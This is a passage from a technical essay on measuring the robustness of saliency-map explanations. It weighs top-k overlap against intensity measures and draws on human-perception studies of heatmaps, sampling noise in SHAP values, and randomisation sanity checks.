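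Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for Flower images and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. An answer counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the altered one. The other three possible answers counted for LENS, namely that the maps were the same, that they were different but both relatable to the image, or that the altered map was preferable. If all four answers were equally likely, 75% would have counted for LENS. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages correspond to 19 and 8 answers out of 27, or a multiple of those numbers. The survey is therefore weak evidence that LENS matches what people see.

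The attacks in these tests did not target LENS either. When the researchers redesigned the top-k attack to lower LENS precision, it became less effective. They suggest that a strong attack may need a quite different approach. Until someone finds such an attack, high LENS scores may overstate how stable the maps are.

### Where the list stops

Both LENS and top-$k$ overlap depend on a parameter that someone must choose. A larger LENS window can only raise the score, but a larger $k$ can raise or lower the overlap, as the two changed maps for the lender's six features show.

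| k | Version A | Version B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% or 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% or 100% | 100% | 83% |

Version A is ahead only if the lender reports two or three reasons. With four or five, A's result depends on how the software breaks the tie between Spouse, Race and Age, which all score 0.1.

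Near ties cause the same trouble in large images. Suppose 30 pixels score far above the rest and the next 100 have almost equal scores. With $k=50$, the top-k set contains the 30 high-scoring pixels and 20 of the 100 similar ones. A tiny change could reorder those 100 at random, and on average only four of the original 20 would stay in the set. The average overlap would then be 34 out of 50, or 68%, compared with 100% for $k=30$, although no score had changed noticeably.

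*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses two measures that avoid this problem. The first accepts any set of $k$ features with the highest possible total score, so choosing between exactly tied features never counts as an error. The second, which earlier researchers proposed, also allows for near ties. If $\phi_{k^*}$ is the lowest score in a correct top-k set, the error is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which every chosen feature scores at least $\phi_{k^*}-\varepsilon$ and every omitted feature scores at most $\phi_{k^*}+\varepsilon$. Swapping the similar pixels would produce almost no error. Replacing Income with Spouse in the lender's top three would give an error of 0.3, because Spouse originally scored 0.4 and the lowest score in the correct set was 0.7. The paper applies these measures to estimated scores, but they would work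 equally well for attacks. The second measure uses the sizes of the scores, so it lacks some of the independence from intensities that made top-k overlap attractive.

The last column of the table gives the overlap expected if an attack put all $n$ features in random order. Each original top-k feature would then have a probability of $k/n$ of staying in the set, so the expected overlap is also $k/n$. COMPAS has 16 features, and with $k=8$ a random list would keep four of the eight on average, an overlap of 50%. It would keep six or more about 7% of the time. In a 784-pixel MNIST image with $k=50$, a random list would keep only about three pixels on average, or 6%.

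These chance levels affect comparisons between datasets. One can allow for them by calculating

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n},$$

which is 0 for a result no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. In the tests of R2ET, the undefended network kept 84% of its top features on COMPAS and 59% on MNIST. After this correction the figures are 68% and 56% (with $k=50$ for MNIST), so the difference between them is about half as large as it first seemed. The correction does not change the order of two networks tested on the same dataset with the same $k$.

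### Features that carry the same information

Two features can also be neighbours in meaning. Suppose the lender records income before tax and income after tax, scaled so that they are nearly equal for every applicant. A linear model could then give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9, and make almost the same predictions. If only one of them was in the top three and the other replaced it, top-k overlap would fall to 67%, although the applicant would learn nothing new. Both features can also drop off the list if the model splits the weight evenly between them. At 0.5 each, they would rank below a feature with a weight of 0.6, even though their combined weight is 1.0.

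Measures of intensity do not solve this problem. The ℓ2 distance between the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 1.13, and their cosine similarity is only 0.22. Summing the scores of features that carry the same information would help both top-k and intensity measures, since the total for income is 1.0 in each case.

*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025), by a different group from R2ET's, addresses correlated features when ranking importance over a whole dataset. Its method, RAMPART, fits many models to random subsets of the data and of the features. Correlated features often land in different subsets, which reduces how much each one lowers the other's measured importance. RAMPART averages the ranks, discards the lower half of the features and repeats the process, so most of the computation goes to features that might reach the top. It identifies the correct ranking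 with high probability if comparisons within a subset are right more than half the time, no top features tie, and some other conditions hold. Ruling out ties excludes the hardest cases. The guarantee also applies only to a dataset's overall ranking, not to the explanation of one prediction after an attack.

### Would the same list appear twice?

Running SHAP or LIME again on the same input can produce a different top-k list. An exact SHAP calculation for 20 features requires the model's output for more than a million subsets of them, so software usually estimates the values from a random sample. LIME generates random inputs near the original and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

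Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether sampling could explain a feature ranking. One starts with the highest-scoring feature and checks whether its lead over every other feature is too large to attribute to sampling. If so, the test moves to the second feature, and it stops at the first one it cannot confirm. Another test checks whether the top-k set contains the right features, regardless of their order.

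As with resistance to attacks, the result depends on the gaps. To confirm that feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$, the estimated number of samples per feature is

$$n' = \frac{z^2\,(v_i + v_j)}{g^2},$$

where $g$ is the estimated gap between the two scores, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the variances of single samples, and $z$ depends on the accepted error rate. For a 5% error rate, $z$ is 1.96. If both variances are 0.25, a gap of 0.1 requires about 190 samples, while a gap of 0.01 requires about 19,000.

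Goldwasser and Hooker tested SHAP explanations of neural networks on five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. On German Credit, which has 20 features, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at a 5% error rate. At a 20% error rate, they confirmed two ranks for the typical input. A lender that ranked three reasons would often give an order that another run might not reproduce.

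The set of top features was easier to confirm than their order. The SPRT-SHAP algorithm keeps sampling until it confirms the top $K$ features or exhausts its budget. For the top five, it confirmed the set for every input in all ten combinations of dataset and error rate, but it confirmed the full order for every input in only one. This supports using a measure that ignores order within the top-k set.

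The tests assume that the errors in different features' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, which Chen, Tang and Allen say is rarely true in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge some dependence in KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, but in all 60 settings the observed error rates stayed within the limits they had set.

Dependence between errors can even help identify the top $k$ features. Kolpaczki and colleagues note that the average squared error of the estimates depends on how much each feature's samples vary, while the choice of the top $k$ depends on the differences between features. If two features' errors rise and fall together, much of the error cancels when they are compared. They designed their algorithms to use this, and found that a method that estimates all the scores well may not be good at finding the top $k$, and vice versa.

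Anyone who measures the top-k overlap of sampled explanations under attack should therefore first run the explanation twice on the unchanged input. If the two top-k lists share only 80% of their features, an overlap of 75% after the attack is weak evidence that the attack had any effect. Plain gradient maps do not have this problem because they involve no sampling.

### Which inputs should have the same list?

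The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of $k$. Kiourti and colleagues compare maps only when the model gives the two inputs similar logits. In one example, they found that random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel altered the predicted class of about half the noisy images, and changes of up to 0.06 altered it for 85%. A test that requires the same class would discard the images whose class changed.

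A separate image generator, trained for each original image, produced inputs that the model treats as similar. The experiments compared saliency methods on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. The MNIST networks, for example, had accuracies of 99% and 69%. The new test ranked the methods in the same order of robustness for both networks. An older test, based on nearby training images, ranked them differently for the two networks. It placed integrated gradients last for the better CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the worse one.

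A consistent order is not necessarily the right one, since poor training could actually make some saliency methods less stable. The test was also looser than its definition suggests. In the examples shown, the predicted class's logit could differ by up to 5. In a two-class network, if the other logit stays the same, a drop of 5 can reduce the predicted class's probability from 99.3% to 50%. If the saliency map changed along with the prediction in such a case, that would not be a sign of fragility. The generated inputs could also be used to test top-k overlap.

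### Regions instead of pixels

Researchers who want stable top-k features can accept most of these criticisms without switching to intensities. The problem of the stroke that moves sideways doesn't arise in the lender's table, because a feature like savings has no neighbouring pixels. For images, researchers can rank regions instead of single pixels. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) divide each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, average the absolute scores in each patch and list the top 20 patches. Moving a map sideways by one pixel replaces only 14 of the 196 scores in each patch, so most averages should change little, though a bright line at the edge of a patch could still cross into the next one.

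Xu and colleagues consider patches less detailed than pixels but much easier for people to interpret, though they did not test this with readers. They leave the effects of $k$ and patch size for later work. Their robustness test compares the patches' effects on the classifier rather than the lists themselves. They cover the top patches and measure the effect, then do the same with the patches listed for a noisy version of the image. If one patch replaces another that affects the classifier equally, the result hardly changes. This would also be a sensible way to treat correlated features.

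The reader's task sometimes determines $k$. Chen, Tang and Allen give the example of genetics, where a study may link hundreds of variants to a disease but laboratories can afford to test only a few dozen. Similarly, a lender that gives three reasons for refusing a loan has clear grounds for preserving the top three features. Where no such limit exists, researchers can report the overlap for a range of $k$.

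Ranking regions instead of pixels has two drawbacks. It leaves fewer items to rank, which can raise the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of 20 from the 256 patches in a 224 by 224 image overlap by 8% on average, compared with 2% for two random selections of 1,000 pixels. The ranking also depends on how one combines the scores within a region. A patch with one pixel that scores 1 and 195 that score zero has an average of about 0.005, so it ranks below a patch in which every pixel scores 0.01. Ranking patches by their highest score instead reverses the order.

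## What people read off a saliency display

The argument for protecting the top-k features of a heatmap depends on the claim that viewers take in only a few items, the highest-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues, who developed R2ET, support this claim partly with an article about the number seven. Psychologists have measured several limits close to seven, but most have little to do with how many features a person notices in a picture.

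### Where the number seven comes from

The article that Chen and colleagues cite, *Why the magic number seven plus or minus two* (Saaty and Ozdemir, 2003), is about the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method in which a person compares options two at a time and states how strongly she prefers one to the other. Her judgements can contradict one another. If she considers price twice as important as location, and location three times as important as size, then price should be six times as important as size, but she might answer four. Saaty and Ozdemir argue that with seven elements or fewer, she can find the judgement that causes most of the inconsistency and correct it, but that with more elements, the inconsistency is too small for her to tell which judgement to revise.

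Comparing seven elements in pairs already takes 21 comparisons. People don't do this when they look at a heatmap, so a limit based on such comparisons does not show how many features a viewer notices.

Saaty and Ozdemir start from Miller's (1956) *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller begins with experiments in which people judged the size of a single quantity. In one, listeners had to identify which of several known tones they heard. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller expresses such limits in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of alternatives a person can tell apart. The limit for pitch was 2.5 bits, or about six tones. The average across all the quantities he lists was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

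These experiments measured how finely people can judge the size of one thing, and defenders of intensities want to preserve the size of a score. The experiments did not measure how many items a person can attend to. Miller's essay also covers short-term memory, which he measures in chunks, the units into which people group what they have to remember. The limit there is also about seven, though Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four.

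Limited memory matters when an applicant has to recall an earlier explanation while she reads a new one, but less so when the heatmap stays on the screen, because she can look at it again.

Whether people can keep track of four items or seven, they can't keep track of the 50 or 100 separate pixels used in R2ET's image tests, or the 1,000 that Ghorbani and colleagues counted.

A defender of top-k sets can reply that people group pixels into regions, so 50 pixels might make up only two or three strokes of a handwritten digit. Miller's work on chunking makes this plausible. But if people attend to regions, then the top regions should stay stable, and $k$ should count regions instead of pixels.

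### Shades, lines and positions

We can use Miller's figures to estimate how much information about an intensity a viewer takes in. The table lists the quantities relevant to saliency displays.

| What people judged | Bits | Levels they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Colours that differ in hue and saturation | 3.6 | 11 to 15 |
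| Position between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

Cleveland and McGill's 1984 work on charts suggests the same. They ranked position on a common scale as the easiest to read accurately, with length lower and shading and colour saturation last, but their experiments tested only position, length and angle.

A viewer who can distinguish about five levels of brightness cannot read a score of 0.30 off a heatmap and would probably not notice if it became 0.34. This counts against any measure that treats every small change in a score as damage. A developer who keeps each pixel's score stable to the second decimal place is preserving detail that the viewer cannot see.

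Readers can't recover exact ranks from a heatmap either when scores are close. Suppose Education ranked third in the lender's map with a score of 0.41 and Spouse ranked fourth with 0.40. Their shades would look the same, so nobody could tell which of them was in the top three. If an attack swapped the two scores, top-3 overlap would fall to 67%, although the heatmap would look unchanged. In a printed list of the top three reasons, the applicant would see Education replaced by Spouse and couldn't tell that the two had almost tied.

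The order of the features may still be easier to read than their saliency intensities. Miller's observers saw or heard one stimulus at a time, whereas a viewer can compare two shades on the same heatmap. She might see that Savings is darker than Education without being able to say how much darker.

Whether people's difficulty in reading shades is a reason to preserve ranks therefore depends on what other displays are possible. With six features, the lender can draw bars from a common baseline or print the numbers, and the applicant will then read the intensities much more accurately. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many to give each one a bar. Going by Miller's figures, a colour scale that varies in hue as well as brightness would help there, but it would still convey no more than about 15 levels.

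### How important does a highlighted word seem?

After judging a shade, the reader has to decide what it implies about the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this second step in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews and told them that a model had classified the sentiment of each one. Every word had a red background, which was deeper for higher saliency scores. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

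The saliency scores were random, so any word could have any shade. If people read the display as intended, the shade alone should have determined their answers. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,442 ratings to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant.

Shade had by far the largest effect on perceived importance, which rose by about ten units on the model's internal scale from the palest to the deepest red. No other factor changed it by much more than one unit. Perceived importance rose almost steadily as the red deepened, so people did not merely divide the words into important and unimportant ones. This supports the claim that readers perceive intensities.

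Several irrelevant factors mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger red area around it, which may explain the rise.
- The same shade received a lower rating in a longer sentence.
- Participants gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning. Schuff and colleagues suspect that they partly answered a different question, namely which words they would have used themselves.
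- Ratings increased as the participants worked through the 150 sentences.

A word of a given shade seemed more important when the other words in its sentence were paler, so its rank had an effect separate from its shade. One participant explained a rating of 3 by writing that the word "seems to be the third darkest". This person used the rank as the rating, which reversed the scale, since 7 was the highest rating.

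This result gives some support to the case for ranks, because it shows that people compare scores with one another. It does not support a cut-off after the top few. The effect was close to a straight line from the first rank to the last, so dropping from second to third place had about the same effect as dropping from eighth to ninth in a sentence of the same length. The study also cannot show which words people would have noticed unprompted, because the researchers chose which word to ask about. Even a reader who would otherwise have looked only at the three darkest words would have had to look at a fourth when asked about it.

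### Repeating the study

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. Shade, word length, sentence length and the order of presentation again affected the ratings, but the effect of rank did not reappear. A word's position in the sentence and its capitalization also affected the ratings, although they had not in the English study.

In another English study, 60 people saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Shade, word length and rank all had significant effects. Shade and word length therefore mattered in all three studies, and rank in two.

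These effects create a problem for both targets. If an attack leaves one word's shade unchanged but darkens the other words, people will probably consider that word less important. Preserving its rank as well may not preserve its perceived importance, because the shades of its neighbours also matter.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) studied this last effect in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Sixty-four people rated words with random scores, and another 36 rated words with SHAP values from a language model. The researchers were interested in pairs such as "New York", where a reader might not treat "York" as a separate word.

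With random scores, the word on the left pulled the rating towards its own importance if the two words formed a phrase. For example, a dark "New" made a moderately red "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark word made the one next to it seem less important. With SHAP values, the word on the right affected ratings within a phrase, pulling those of pale words towards its own importance and pushing those of moderately red words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on one another. Both experiments show that neighbours matter, but the evidence is too inconsistent to predict how they would affect the reading of a particular explanation.

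Their experiment with random scores also found no significant effect of rank ($p = 0.115$). Some of the apparent effect of rank in 2022 may have come from neighbouring words, which the earlier analysis did not include. The evidence that people respond to rank itself is therefore mixed. Shade was again the strongest factor.

The SHAP experiment also illustrates that people cannot recover the actual scores from the shades without a legend. Jacovi and colleagues stretched the color scale so that the largest score in the data, 0.405, received the deepest red. A participant who took full red to mean 1 would have overestimated every score by a factor of about 2.5.

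### Bars and corrected shades

The study with 60 people also compared three displays, and each participant saw 50 sentences in each. The first was the ordinary red shading. The second was a bar chart with one bar per word, all the same width, and with 0 marked at the bottom and 1 at the top. For the third, Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from their first study to predict which words people would underestimate or overestimate, then shaded the underestimated words darker and the overestimated ones paler.

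Bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if longer words had seemed more important because of their larger red areas. Otherwise, perceived importance varied with score in a similar way for bars and shades, which Schuff and colleagues call remarkable given how different the displays look. Participants gave somewhat lower ratings overall with bars.

Correcting the shades for the average reader's errors removed the effect of presentation order, but replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. It also raised the ratings of words with low scores.

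Neither alternative removed the effect of rank. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to remove it, because a bar with fixed end points should let people judge each word on its own. People still compared the words, which suggests that they don't do so only because shades are hard to judge. This is another reason for anyone who wants to preserve intensities to preserve the proportions between scores as well as the individual scores.

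The study's results show that bars remove one distortion. The study did not test whether people read numbers off bars more accurately, since no score had a correct rating, and its results don't settle how much of the advantage in Miller's table applies to explanations.

### Maps with a cut-off and maps with shades

A top-k set can be displayed by showing only the pixels above a threshold. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared such binary masks with heatmaps and with contour lines drawn at five levels of saliency. If viewers pay attention only to which pixels score highest, the masks should work as well as the heatmaps.

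The researchers divided 90 people equally among the three displays. The saliency maps came from GradCAM, a method that coarsely highlights the regions behind an image classifier's prediction. In each of 60 trials, participants saw one photograph and nine versions of its map, which differed in the threshold of the mask, the lowest contour or the range of scores covered by the colours. They selected every version that captured the object in the photograph well.

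Zhao and colleagues chose maps that only partly matched the object, because a very good or very bad match would look the same in any display. They measured the match as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. People accepted more versions as the match improved, especially with heatmaps and contours. When the match rose by 0.25, they accepted an estimated 2.0 or so more versions with heatmaps, about 2.1 more with contours and about 1.1 more with masks.

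An example with a polar bear suggests why. The saliency map was bright on the upper and lower parts of the animal and darker between them. A participant who saw the heatmap seemed to overlook the dim areas around the bear and accept the darker waist as part of it. The mask showed the two halves as disconnected, and the participant who saw it was less tolerant. Viewers also accepted maps that extended beyond the object more often than maps that covered too little of it, and this preference was stronger for heatmaps and contours. They could apparently discount the faint parts of an oversized map, which a mask does not allow.

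This is the most direct evidence that people use more than the set of top pixels. However, accepting more versions doesn't necessarily mean understanding the model better, and no version was objectively correct. The comparison also depends on the choice of the nine versions. Some masks may have been useless because their thresholds were so low or so high that they covered nearly everything or nearly nothing, not because they lacked shades.

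Two further results suggest that viewers need only limited detail about intensity. There was no significant difference between heatmaps, which use a continuous scale, and contours, which use five levels. This fits Miller's figure for brightness quite well, though the contours also had different colours and shapes. For heatmaps, the score at which the colours began influenced responses more than the score at which they reached their maximum. It therefore seems to matter a great deal where a map fades into the background, since this determines which regions appear at all.

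If people distinguish around five levels, a developer may only need to keep each region within its level, a compromise between fixing every score and reducing the map to a single top-k set. For the lender, Savings would have to stay clearly ahead of Income, but a change from 1.2 to 1.1 would not matter.

### Does it help to show fewer features?

The attention argument also implies that people should do better with a short list than with a long one, but whether they do depends on the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the output of a housing-price model better when it used two features than when it used eight. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) looked for a similar benefit in another task with housing prices.

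They recruited 796 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In each of ten trials, participants saw bar charts explaining two models that priced Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. The charts showed between 1 and 19 features. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The New York model was the correct answer because the test listings came from New York.

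Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected the choice. Their estimate of the effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06, but that interval may still include a large effect. If the estimate is per additional feature on the usual log-odds scale, an effect at the upper end would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% with 1 feature to about 75% with 19.

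The explanations also helped very little in this task. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP values, compared with 54.8% with bars of random lengths and 50.9% with one of the two simple linear models. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw random bars may have chosen the model with the lower error in the example shown. That rule would have been right 50% of the time with one version of the data and 60% with the other, close to the participants' 49.5% and 60.2%. If the participants were not relying on the bars, changing the number of bars could hardly have helped or harmed them.

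These studies varied how many features people saw, not which features survived an attack. The advantage of two features over eight also came from a simpler model. In a model with eight features, the two highest-scoring ones might not have been enough to predict the output, since the other six could still change it.

### Limited time and unchanging explanations

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) varied the explanations while keeping the model the same. They constructed the explanations for each task rather than using an existing saliency method. The explanations were as faithful as possible, sparse (with many scores set to zero), robust, or both sparse and robust.

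The participants gave medical treatment to imaginary aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. The explanation gave each of an alien's measurements a positive or negative score. After 10 practice cases with correct answers, each participant did 30 test cases of one task. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of only 10 people for each combination of task and explanation.

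One task was to predict a diagnosis from the measurements and their scores. The correct method is to multiply each measurement by its score and add the results. Nofshin and colleagues expected people under time pressure to consider only the largest scores, and therefore to do best with sparse explanations. Sparse explanations did do best in a simulation of users who considered only the top two scores. The evidence from real people is unclear. The researchers write that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure, but their results for all participants show no significant difference between explanations in that condition.

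In a second task, people had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement in the diagnosis. They did significantly better with faithful explanations than with any of the others. The forbidden measurement often had a small score, around 0.05, which a sparse explanation could leave out. Four participants misread the display by checking whether the forbidden measurement's score was the smallest rather than whether it was zero.

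This result casts some doubt on the claim that only the top features matter to a reader. In the lender's original map, Race scores 0.1 and comes last. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan can probably ignore it, but a regulator who wants to know whether the classifier uses race at all cannot. If the score for Race fell from 0.1 to zero, neither top-3 overlap nor rank correlation would change. The ℓ2 distance between the two maps would be only 0.1, so a measure of intensities would detect the change but make it look minor.

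Of the three tasks, only the third favoured robustness. It asked people whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall if one measurement changed. Across all participants, robust explanations significantly outperformed only sparse ones. Among the higher-scoring half of participants in each condition, robust explanations outperformed every alternative. But that comparison includes only about five people per condition, selected by the same scores it compares.

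Robust explanations also helped in an unexpected way. Several participants who received them worked out the answer from the practice cases without using the explanation. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore, so people could concentrate on the measurements. If so, stability helped in this task without improving what anyone learned from the explanation.

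Their definition of robustness limits the difference between two explanations relative to the distance between the two inputs, so it belongs with the measures of intensity. But the experiment cannot distinguish preserving intensities from preserving the top-k features. In the example they print, the robust explanation has exactly the same scores for both inputs, so its top-k features, complete ranking and intensities are all preserved equally well.

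### Comparing the two targets with readers

None of these studies showed people the effects of protecting ranks alongside the effects of protecting intensities. The survey by Kamath and colleagues asked viewers about pairs of maps, but it compared top-k overlap with LENS, and neither measure depends on how much higher one top pixel scores than another.

An experiment could test whether people rely on the top-k features or the saliency intensities by using two kinds of change. In one, Savings would stay first but lose almost all of its lead, as in the earlier example, where the scores went from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. In the other, two features with scores of 0.41 and 0.40 would swap third and fourth place. Participants would see the explanation before and after the change, state the main reasons for the refusal and decide what they would do to get the loan.

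Existing results suggest that the display would strongly affect the outcome. With shades or bars, the first change should alter people's answers far more than the second, because perceived importance followed the score closely in all three studies by Schuff and colleagues. A plain list of three reasons would show only the second change.

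## What looking at the maps can and cannot settle

Papers on both sides print saliency maps from before and after an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues printed maps that an attack had turned into a different picture, and Chen and colleagues printed maps of digits that hardly changed under attack when the network had been trained with R2ET. Such pictures are persuasive because readers feel they are seeing the result for themselves. But readers see only displayed shades, and the software that produces those shades can create or remove a difference between two maps.

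### From scores to shades

The software often starts by dropping the minus signs. It then usually divides every score by the highest score in the same map, so the top pixel always gets the full colour. Before dividing, some programs clip the scores by lowering every score above a chosen percentile, say the 99th, to the value at that percentile. Others smooth the map by replacing each score with an average over the neighbouring pixels. Finally, a colour scale turns the numbers into shades.

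The table shows how scaling affects a map of five pixels. In one changed map, the fifth pixel's score rises to 8.0 and the others stay the same. In the other, every score is halved. Shades are percentages of the full colour.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shades | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Scores with one outlier | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
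| Shades | 10% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 100% |
| Halved scores | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Shades | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Adding the outlier makes the first four pixels almost vanish, although their scores have not changed. A viewer would probably conclude that the model had stopped using them. The halved map looks exactly like the original, even though the ℓ2 distance between them is 0.55, half the original's ℓ2 norm.

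Clipping restores the contrast that the outlier removed, but it hides differences among the highest scores. If the software treats every score above 0.8 as 0.8, the first four pixels get their old shades back and the fifth gets the full colour, but the map doesn't show that the fifth scores ten times as much as the first. In a 224 by 224 image, clipping at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same full colour. The top 100 could swap scores with the next 100, which would reduce top-100 overlap to zero without changing the picture.

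Smoothing hides small movements. Averaging over a 3 by 3 window spreads one bright pixel over nine. If the bright pixel moves one column to the side, six of the nine stay lit, so the viewer sees a slightly shifted patch even though the top-1 overlap is zero.

Using the same scale for both maps would reveal the halving, because the second map would be paler. Whether viewers should see it depends on the saliency method, since the total has a clear meaning for integrated gradients but not for plain gradients. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled their maps from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that this loses the total that integrated gradients preserves, but argued that it does not affect how people perceive the pictures. That is probably right, but it means the pictures can't show whether the total was stable.

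### The digits, the ship and the deer

Chen and colleagues compare maps visually in the 2023 version of their paper, using a pair of handwritten 3s from MNIST, and a ship and a deer from CIFAR-10. They show each map before and after a ranking attack for four networks: one without a defence, one trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), one with R2ET and one with R2ET-mm. The maps show only the top 50 pixels of the digits and the top 100 of the photographs, with darker colours for higher scores. The top-k overlap appears on each map as a number.

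These pictures already favor the top-k view because they leave about 94% of each digit's pixels and 90% of each photograph's blank. The viewer therefore sees the same changes that top-k overlap counts, along with some shading within the top-k set. So if the maps with high overlap look more stable, that is no evidence that top-k overlap matches human perception. The viewer can also see from the printed numbers which maps ought to look stable. In another figure, Chen and colleagues draw dashed blue boxes around the top features, which also directs the viewer's attention to them.

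In the digit example, 30% to 50% of the undefended network's top 50 pixels dropped out of that group. For the two R2ET networks, overlap stayed above 90%, and the researchers had difficulty seeing any change. In the ship example, R2ET's overlap was about 90%, well above the CIFAR-10 averages of 75% to 78%, so this example makes the method look better than it usually is.

The researchers also use the maps to draw a conclusion about which features the networks rely on. They hope that R2ET leads networks to rely on important features, such as "pixels covering the digits", because a network that consistently relied on irrelevant ones would be useless in practice. They count it in R2ET's favour that the top pixels of the R2ET networks formed recognisable parts of the digits, while those of the other two networks did not.

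The pixels that matter to a classifier may not lie on the digit. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in lacking strokes on the left, so a good classifier should react strongly if ink appears there. A correct map of absolute gradients would highlight that empty background and look worse to a person than a map that traced the strokes. The faithfulness tests on MNIST, where removing R2ET's top pixels changed the prediction more, are better evidence that its maps are sound than how the maps look.

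The ship image raises a similar problem. Before the attack, all four networks' maps highlighted the front of the hull. Afterwards, the maps of the two networks without R2ET also included the wheelhouse. Chen and colleagues concede that the wheelhouse may be one of the reasons for the classification, but object that the inconsistency causes confusion and mistrust. The picture doesn't show how large the inconsistency was. If the wheelhouse pixels had ranked just outside the top 100 before the attack, a tiny change in their scores would have been enough to bring them in. A full map with a fixed colour scale would have shown how much the scores changed.

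### Maps of scrambled networks

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier and needs no training, so its output cannot explain a prediction. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to the maps of some saliency methods. They therefore developed two tests that don't depend on whether a map looks sensible.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. One version starts at the output and works down towards the input, randomising one more layer each time. The other randomises a single layer and leaves the rest alone. A method that explains the network should produce a very different map once the network has lost what it learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network can only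 guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

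The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3. Spearman's correlation with the original map stayed high when they used absolute scores, as did structural similarity and a measure that compares the directions of edges. But when they kept the signs of the scores, Spearman's correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

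They attribute this to integrated gradients multiplying an accumulated gradient by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero for any network. Suppose 150 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels contain ink of equal brightness, and two unrelated networks assign random gradients to them. The measures then compare the two maps as follows.

| Measure | Minus signs dropped | Minus signs kept |
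|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.985 | about 0 |
| Top-50 overlap | 33% | 33% |
| Cosine similarity | about 0.64 | about 0 |

The correlation is nearly perfect because both maps put the same 634 black pixels at the bottom. Top-50 overlap is far above the 6% expected if the top pixels could lie anywhere, because in both maps they must lie on the ink. (With the signs kept, this assumes that at least 50 ink pixels score above zero.) The cosine figure, which assumes normally distributed gradients, is high because lists without negative numbers point in broadly similar directions. So absolute values can make unrelated maps look alike on both top-k and intensity measures.

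These tests change the network and keep the input, whereas an explanation attack does the reverse. An edge detector would score very well under attack on either top-k overlap or ℓ2 distance, because an imperceptible change to a photograph barely moves its edges. A stable map may therefore come from a method that ignores the network. Most of R2ET's main tests avoid this problem because they use plain gradients.

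### Objections to the scrambling tests

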